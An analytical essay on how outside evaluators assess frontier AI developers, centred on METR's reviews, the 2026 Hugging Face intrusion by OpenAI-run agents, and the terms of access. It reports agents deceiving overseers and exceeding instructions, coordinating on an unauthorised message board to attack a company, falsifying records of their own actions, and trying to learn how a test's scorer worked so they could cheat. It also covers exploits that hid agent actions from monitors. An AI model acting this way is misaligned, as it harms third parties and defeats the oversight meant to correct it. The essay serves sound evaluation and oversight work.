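The findings on means, or what the agents were able to do, depended least on the developers' records. METR ran the models on four of its own benchmarks, two other benchmarks, and eight open-ended challenges. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. The developers' accounts of how they used agents added detail, but a reader who distrusted those accounts could still use METR's test results.

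To assess agents' motives, METR combined its own tests with public reports and incidents that developers had disclosed privately. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the tasks, or appear to finish them. METR had seen some of this behaviour itself. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, but this more reassuring finding depends on developers having noticed any such case and told METR.

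The findings on opportunity relied most on the developers. METR thought monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, largely because none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing some of it down. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it writes the next token. If the limit were 100 steps, the model would have to write something down at least nine times to finish a calculation with 1,000 such steps. An evaluator can't determine a model's architecture from its replies, so METR needed non-public information from the developers. METR partly checked its conclusion by measuring how the models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning.

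But a model that has to write down its reasoning could still write something misleading. To assess this risk, METR ran its own experiments and also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Those statements rule out a deliberate policy, but such training could still have happened by accident, for example if a software error passed the trace to a grader.

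Findings like these can also go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released six months after METR's assessment, reportedly uses a looped design that lets the model take more steps before writing anything. A new assessment would need new information about the architecture.

### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *What happened*, a newsletter account of the intrusion, the public learned on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, and on 21 July that the agents ran on OpenAI's models. Hugging Face could study what the agents had done on its servers, but OpenAI held the records of their instructions and reasoning.

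OpenAI investigated, and also gave access to a team from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the outside team published their findings at about the same time, in late August. METR and Redwood worked together, so their report counts as one piece of evidence. It isn't wholly independent of OpenAI's report, which drew on the team's findings. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check the claims in it.

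*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to join the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which the report calls HPIM, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

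#### What the investigators had

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces, many of them millions of tokens long. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times.

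How OpenAI selected the transcripts affected what the investigators could learn from them. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for studying how the attack unfolded, but were less likely to include agents that stayed out of it. For the third visit, OpenAI added transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they took part in the attack. The investigators could then look at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90% had taken part.

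To check for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced every message, agents outside the set could still have produced up to about 3% of the activity. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches.

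Some of the records were also unreliable. Agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. Mahran's theory of observers implies that a log is an independent check on an agent only if the agent can't write to it.

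The investigators had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught them.

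#### Motive and coordination

Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents that broke into a company's private datasets during a test mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, although to an outsider they would seem to be looking for the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. An investigator could learn what the agents expected from their traces, but would need OpenAI's configuration of the test to establish that they were wrong.

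The figures behind this conclusion are less decisive. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

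The evidence of coordination is stronger because the messages exist separately from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators could match them to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. One agent sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it, which suggests a true share between about 15% and 50%. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

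Why the agents cooperated so readily remains unclear. One OpenAI researcher said that training had taught them to collaborate in certain situations. OpenAI's training records could show how often that happened and what the training rewarded, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators also couldn't run HPIM, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they couldn't change one feature of the situation and see whether the agents still attacked. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. OpenAI's system logs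 might show what it was.

A fuller inquiry would also need records from training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the data and see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Would a test of the final checkpoint have caught it?

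Apollo Research published its case for studying training runs on 5 July, three days before the agents set up the message board. It argues that tests of a final checkpoint will not be enough to assess scheming. A scheming model can escape detection in such a test if it chooses its moments well and overseers do not understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. Apollo Research thinks an earlier checkpoint is likely to be less skilled at hiding or easier to understand, though it is very uncertain about this.

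The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit that description. They often wrote in their traces that the attack was outside their task, and they acted flagrantly. By Apollo's criteria, then, a test of a finished model could have exposed their willingness to break rules for a score. METR had already found that tendency in early 2026, when it reported that agents often overreached on hard tasks.

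However, OpenAI could know about the tendency without foreseeing this attack. Most of the agents ran on HPIM, which OpenAI never intended to release, so there would have been no pre-release test to catch the attack. The attack also depended on conditions that a test of a single agent lacks, such as impossible tasks, days of running time, and many other agents within reach.

Outsiders did evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, so it provides a partial test of Apollo's argument. METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, raw reasoning traces, and updated answers to some of the questions from its Frontier Risk Report. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. That finding can be correct even though some GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the attack, because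 Apollo was looking for catastrophic scheming and the agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

A tester could have recreated the right conditions, but only after thinking of them. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so an outsider who had read the training transcripts might have had up to two months' warning. This supports Apollo's proposal to let outsiders inspect training data. It gives less support to testing earlier checkpoints, because an earlier checkpoint running alone might have looked as harmless as the final one.

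OpenAI already had those training records when it approved restarting its experiments on 7 July, three days after its agents caused an outage. The records could have prevented the attack only if someone had read them in time, understood them, and had the authority to delay the tests.

### Taking the developer's word

Evaluators can't check every record, so they sometimes accept an attestation, which is a developer's formal statement that something is true. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 is an early example. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning traces helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But the review could have been misleading if training had taught GPT-5 to leave incriminating thoughts out of its traces. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident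 that its measurements and monitoring results were sound.

Readers will find it harder to judge how much those answers show, because the exact wording isn't public. METR's Lucas Sato lists the wording among the details METR redacted, but says the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions. The wording matters because "no grader penalised the model for its reasoning" could be true even if the developer's staff had repeatedly added training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. "Nothing in training depended on the content of reasoning traces" would rule out both practices, but a careful lawyer would be much more reluctant to approve that statement.

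The value of an attestation depends on how likely the developer would be to make it if it were false. Let $r$ be the probability that a claim is true before the developer attests to it, and $q$ the probability that the developer would attest to it even if it were false, whether through dishonesty or by mistake. If developers always attest to true claims when asked, the probability that the claim is true after an attestation is

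$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,q}$$

Suppose that $r$ is 80%. If the developer would sign a false statement half the time, its signature raises the probability to about 89%. If it would do so only a tenth of the time, the probability rises to about 98%. If it would sign anything, the probability stays at 80%.

Evaluators can lower $q$ by asking for precise wording, having someone who knows the facts sign the statement, and keeping a right to inspect the records later. Penalties for false statements also help, but they deter dishonesty more than they prevent honest mistakes, which are a real possibility when hundreds of people work on a training run and no one person knows everything that went into it.

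In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI attested to three things, including that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted. The investigators had some evidence of their own for this, because they read parts of many transcripts and saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI also attested that it had erased an earlier message board when it moved to a fresh system on 6 July, and the investigators saw no messages from before the move.

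OpenAI's third attestation was that the investigators were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. They had seen only one transcript from that period, so they relied almost entirely on OpenAI's word. The statement also depends partly on OpenAI's judgement of what was "critical". An evaluator could instead ask for a list of every security alert in those ten days, which would leave the developer less to interpret.

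Evaluators may also need a developer's attestation before they can publish what they learn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI therefore can't count on keeping it secret when it refuses to confirm something awkward, although readers may never learn what the staff member said.

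## What access do evaluators get, and on what terms?

Developers nearly always grant access voluntarily, so outside evaluators have to negotiate both what they may see and what they may publish. A developer can be generous about one and strict about the other. METR (2026) describes an exercise inside Anthropic that tested what a misbehaving AI agent could get past the company's monitoring. The exercise revealed several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched, and METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic received a 26-page report, some METR staff received a redacted version, and everyone else received only a summary.

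### Outside evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Many outside evaluations take place shortly before a model's release. OpenAI has supported such tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Anthropic describes its arrangement with the US and UK governments' institutes as ongoing testing of its systems.

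In other cases, the developer writes a risk report and the outsider checks its argument. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, along with other materials. A review can also lead the developer to change the report. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the section on AI systems that automate research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The original covers the section as METR first received it, and the updated version anticipates changes METR expected Anthropic to make before publication. METR recommends the original. Both versions include an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how Anthropic's changes affected METR's opinion. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's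 August risk report, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026).

Evaluators have also begun to work inside developers. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to look for flaws in its monitoring of AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but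 the researchers haven't verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, and the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the nonprofits could not independently disclose those redactions. They expect more transparency in future evaluations.

The table lists these and other outside evaluations from the two years.

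| When | Evaluator and subject | Access beyond ordinary prompting | Time, if known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, on OpenAI's o3 | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | – | Future of Life Institute |
| Summer 2025 | METR, on GPT-5 | Reasoning traces, answers to an assurance checklist | – | METR |
| September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model before release | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
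| October 2025 | METR, on Anthropic's pilot risk report | Unredacted documents, written answers, staff interviews | – | METR |
| February to March 2026 | METR, on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Raw reasoning traces, non-public information on use and monitoring | Report covers 16 February to 16 March | METR |
| March 2026 | METR, on Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Reviewed version arrived 3 March | METR |
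| By March 2026 | METR, on Anthropic's monitoring of agents | Attacks on the monitoring from inside the company | – | METR |
| By May 2026 | METR, on the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report | The section as first written, and planned changes | – | METR |
| Mid-2026 | METR, on GPT-5.6 Sol | Version without the usual safeguards, raw reasoning traces, written answers | – | METR |
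| July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, on OpenAI's monitoring of agents | Internal code, documentation, some staff | 21 July to 11 August | The Straits Times |
| July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, on the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Six days on site | Wijk and colleagues |
| Autumn 2026 | SecureBio, on the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | A narrowly scoped review | – | Channel NewsAsia |

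METR, a small nonprofit, appears in ten of the twelve rows. The table isn't a fair sample of who gets access, because evaluators who publish little about their terms are easy to miss. Still, much of the public's inside knowledge of these companies comes through METR.

No row lists activations, gradients or weights. In these cases, developers were more willing to share documents and raw reasoning than to let outsiders run white-box tools.

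The visits were also short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators initially had only two days on site and were later invited back twice. Three people for six days makes 18 person-days. The review of OpenAI's monitoring lasted 16 working days, or at most 32 person-days for two researchers. For comparison, the blue team in the sandbagging game had 30 eight-hour person-days for five models and still ran out of time. Less than a week is enough to run many standard tests on a new model, but it leaves little time to follow up a strange result with a new test.

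### What developers ask of evaluators

An evaluator may also have to change how she runs her tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems from an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It has since resumed them and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

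By default, evaluators should run the model in a sealed environment with no internet access. Before the real test, they should confirm that each task can be solved and have the model try to escape while people watch closely. During the test, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model exceeds its permitted limits. An evaluator who sees none of the reasoning, or only a delayed summary of it, would struggle to monitor the run this way.

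Some of these practices affect what a test can show. Anthropic wants every prompt to state the limits of the exercise as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". It prefers this to "You do not have internet access" because the models in the July incidents had been told something similar, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. The new wording seems safer, but the evaluator then learns whether a model obeys an explicit limit, not whether it would have respected it if nobody had mentioned it. A standard list of limits in every prompt could also help a model recognise a test.

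### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control in negotiations as of 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and another was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time.

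Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and said that redacting confidential information was its standard practice. Reuters had also seen a contract under which a developer could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. One of the unnamed people said that by 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have changed.

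A week later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

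The exception for architecture could matter a lot, because METR relied on architectural details when it judged that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR may therefore get the information when it needs it, but Anthropic decides whether to share it.

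Customer data is a more ordinary exception, and there are good privacy reasons for it. But the exception means METR can more easily study how Claude behaves in tests and inside Anthropic than how it behaves with customers.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. The six team members also work apart from the rest of METR. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the team to ask colleagues to check its evidence.

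An evaluator with this kind of access can look for mistakes the developer has missed. Anthropic disclosed in August that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on models' reasoning traces. Before anyone found the misconfigurations, an employee could have attested in good faith that this had never happened. Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. An outsider who could read the warnings could re-examine a sample of the dismissals, which would be impossible with access to only the finished model.

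#### The three tiers

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Channel NewsAsia describes the tiers as follows:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they can challenge publicly.
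- In the third, they have employee-like access, and publication rights similar to those in the second.

SecureBio is in the first tier. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face is in early discussions.

Anthropic says evaluators of advanced models need expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Evaluators in the first tier lack that freedom to publish. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the evaluators learn how its models work and the two sides get to know each other. This is a reasonable way to avoid errors and leaks in a first report, but if the report contains no objections, readers can't tell whether the evaluator had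 none or Anthropic didn't approve them.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator, whereas banks don't choose their examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The four have separate agreements and different jobs.

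Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months finding out whether models try to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. If all six work full-time, that comes to roughly 500 person-days, far more than any of the visits described above. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The nonprofit research lab will assess how well those tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

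METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its attempts. Goodfire, which builds tools for interpreting models' internals, will use them on OpenAI's models during training.

Some details of the limits come from the assessors' posts, and others from press coverage such as Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

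| Assessor | May see | For how long, if known | Employees it may speak to | Limits on access or publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Four months | Those OpenAI has approved in advance. It must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and can request redactions of confidential material | Mowshowitz, Mother Jones, Boise State Public Radio |
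| Goodfire | Model internals, read with its own tools | – | – | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings | Mowshowitz |
| METR | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records from one training run | – | – | Narrower scope than METR had proposed | Mowshowitz, Mother Jones |
| Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning traces. Also selected alignment tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents | Six weeks from early December | Those OpenAI has approved in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. No published results on internal-only models | Transluce, Mother Jones |

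Apollo's list includes records of training interventions, which could show whether OpenAI's staff indirectly trained models to write nicer-looking reasoning. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It plans one report on the training claim and another on the other three. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

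METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches within the chosen run, which should help it find failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Problems that arose only in another run would be outside its scope. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced role centres on model internals. Mowshowitz thinks this role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. The work could still make models safer, but an outsider would have less reason to treat it as independent evidence. Mowshowitz also relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own.

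Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

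Two of the restrictions could weaken the public report considerably. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", and most of what Transluce learns inside the company will be non-public. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found during its pilot that a similar model would attack outside companies, it could not include that in its public report. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted version, so someone with authority over OpenAI would still learn about it.

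### The dispute over Altman's pledge

When Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. Critics say the November terms fall well short of that promise.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, she said. She values interviews because employees tell outside researchers what they are missing. Assessors who can speak only to approved employees are less likely to hear about problems they haven't thought to ask about. An employee with a concern may also hesitate to approach an assessor who has to involve OpenAI before discussing it.

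Mother Jones objects more broadly that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but readers can check most of the magazine's points against the assessors' published terms. Assessors can reasonably have different terms, since one who studies training needs different records from one who studies monitors, but the differences make the four sets of findings harder to compare.

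OpenAI responds that no standard for embedded evaluations exists yet. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns so that the industry can establish good practice. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, describes the access as deep and says it covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

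The critics seem to be right that the terms don't amount to employee-like access. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI is also right that the industry has no agreed standard, but it had examples to work from. Anthropic had announced broader terms for METR a month earlier. The day before that announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, which is close to access parity.

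OpenAI's programme looks better when compared with the access outsiders had before, because the assessors will see checkpoints, training data and transcripts that testers of a finished model never get. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to do it. But he thinks it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and he finds it telling that OpenAI linked the programme to a White House accord without mentioning that commitment.

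#### The dismissals

The dispute became more heated because OpenAI had fired three safety employees, who later said they were worried that the company was walking back its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise had been "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He also wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors actually got employee-level access.

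OpenAI's statement to the broadcaster defended the assessment programme. Boise State Public Radio doesn't report why the company dismissed the three, and nothing in its account shows that their views on outside access were the reason. Korbak knew how OpenAI dealt with outside investigators, so his opinion of the new terms deserves some weight. His claim about the company's intentions is harder to assess, because OpenAI had recently fired him and describes its intentions differently. If OpenAI gives Transluce much broader access in 2027, that will count against his claim.

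### What laws and codes require

Both companies connect their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September 2026. The signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro, described this as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, and *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), NDTV Profit's report on the signing, describes it as legally unenforceable. The pledge also leaves each company and its evaluator to decide what the evaluator may see, so OpenAI could plausibly keep it on terms that break Altman's promise.

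State laws in the US have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how far third-party evaluators were involved. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. These summaries give officials some development information that the public doesn't see, but developers write them, and the act doesn't empower the state to run its own tests on the model. The act also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, which gives officials another way to learn what a developer hasn't told them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

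The European Union asks for more, partly through its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta declined in 2025. Signatories agree to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find anyone suitable. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access and enough time, with 20 business days as the Code's benchmark for most evaluations.

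"Appropriate" is open to interpretation, but the Code is more specific about access after release. Signatories should give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This goes beyond ordinary outputs but doesn't guarantee access to activations or weights.

The European Commission can compel access under the AI Act. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. The technical documentation that developers must keep for the Commission's AI Office covers the model's architecture and training, so the Commission can require a kind of information that Anthropic withholds from METR by default. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the documents don't establish whether the developer is complying with the law, or if the Commission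 wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the developer's ordinary programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the AI Office suspected that a developer had trained a model to leave incriminating reasoning out of its traces, it could ask for records of what each grader had received during training. If the records were incomplete, it could ask to test the model and read the source code that passed text to the graders. Article 92 doesn't mention activations, gradients or weights. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include running white-box tools on the developer's servers, but a developer might contest that.

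The power belongs to the Commission, which can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. METR or Transluce could use this power only if the Commission appointed them.

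## Why does it matter who chooses the access?

Unless the Commission uses its powers, developers mostly decide what outside evaluators may see. This affects what finding no problems means, because how well an evaluation can detect problems depends on what the evaluator could examine.

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of models like the one under evaluation have a hidden flaw, and that the evaluation never raises a false alarm. If an evaluator who can only send prompts would find the flaw 30% of the time, a clean result leaves a 7.2% chance that the model has it. If an evaluator with access to the developer's records and the model's internals would find it 90% of the time, a clean result leaves a 1.1% chance. Both evaluators could truthfully report that they found no evidence of a flaw. The developer decides which evaluation takes place and benefits from a clean result.

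### What a reader can learn from a refusal

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers refuse access to their records 60% of the time when their model has a flaw and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw, and 60 of their developers refuse, as do 180 of the other 900 developers. So 60 of the 240 refusals come from developers of flawed models, and a refusal alone raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 25%.

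The evaluator may then run the weaker test anyway. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a flaw at the start, $r_F$ and $r_N$ the refusal rates with and without a flaw, and $d$ the detection power of the test that remains. If the refusal doesn't affect the weaker test's chance of finding the flaw, the odds of a flaw after a refusal and a clean result are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{r_F}{r_N}\cdot(1-d)$$

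With the numbers above, the odds are 1/9 × 3 × 0.7, which is a probability of about 19%. A reader who ignored the refusal would put it at 7.2%. Although the model passed its test, the reader should be more worried than before the evaluator requested access, when the probability was 10%. The remaining test would have to catch two thirds of flaws to bring the probability back down to that level.

A developer's decision to grant access is also evidence. It lowers the probability of a problem to about 5% before the evaluator has looked at anything, and a clean result from the stronger test then lowers it to about 0.6%.

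### Scope, timing, version and publication

Developers can usually limit an assessment without refusing access. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

An evaluator's report can mislead readers even when she has seen most of a developer's records. A developer might have five sets of training records, only one of which contains evidence of a flaw. If it opens the other four, the evaluator can report that she read four of the five sets, but she could not have found the flaw in them. The developer may not have meant to hide anything, and may have withheld the fifth set because it was commercially sensitive or because staff had never organised it.

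The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much the timing of access can matter. The researchers found that over 90% of a large group of agents had joined the attack. According to The Indian Express, that finding came from transcripts that OpenAI supplied only for the third visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, the public report would have lacked that finding.

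Results can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to include the assumptions they depend on, and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

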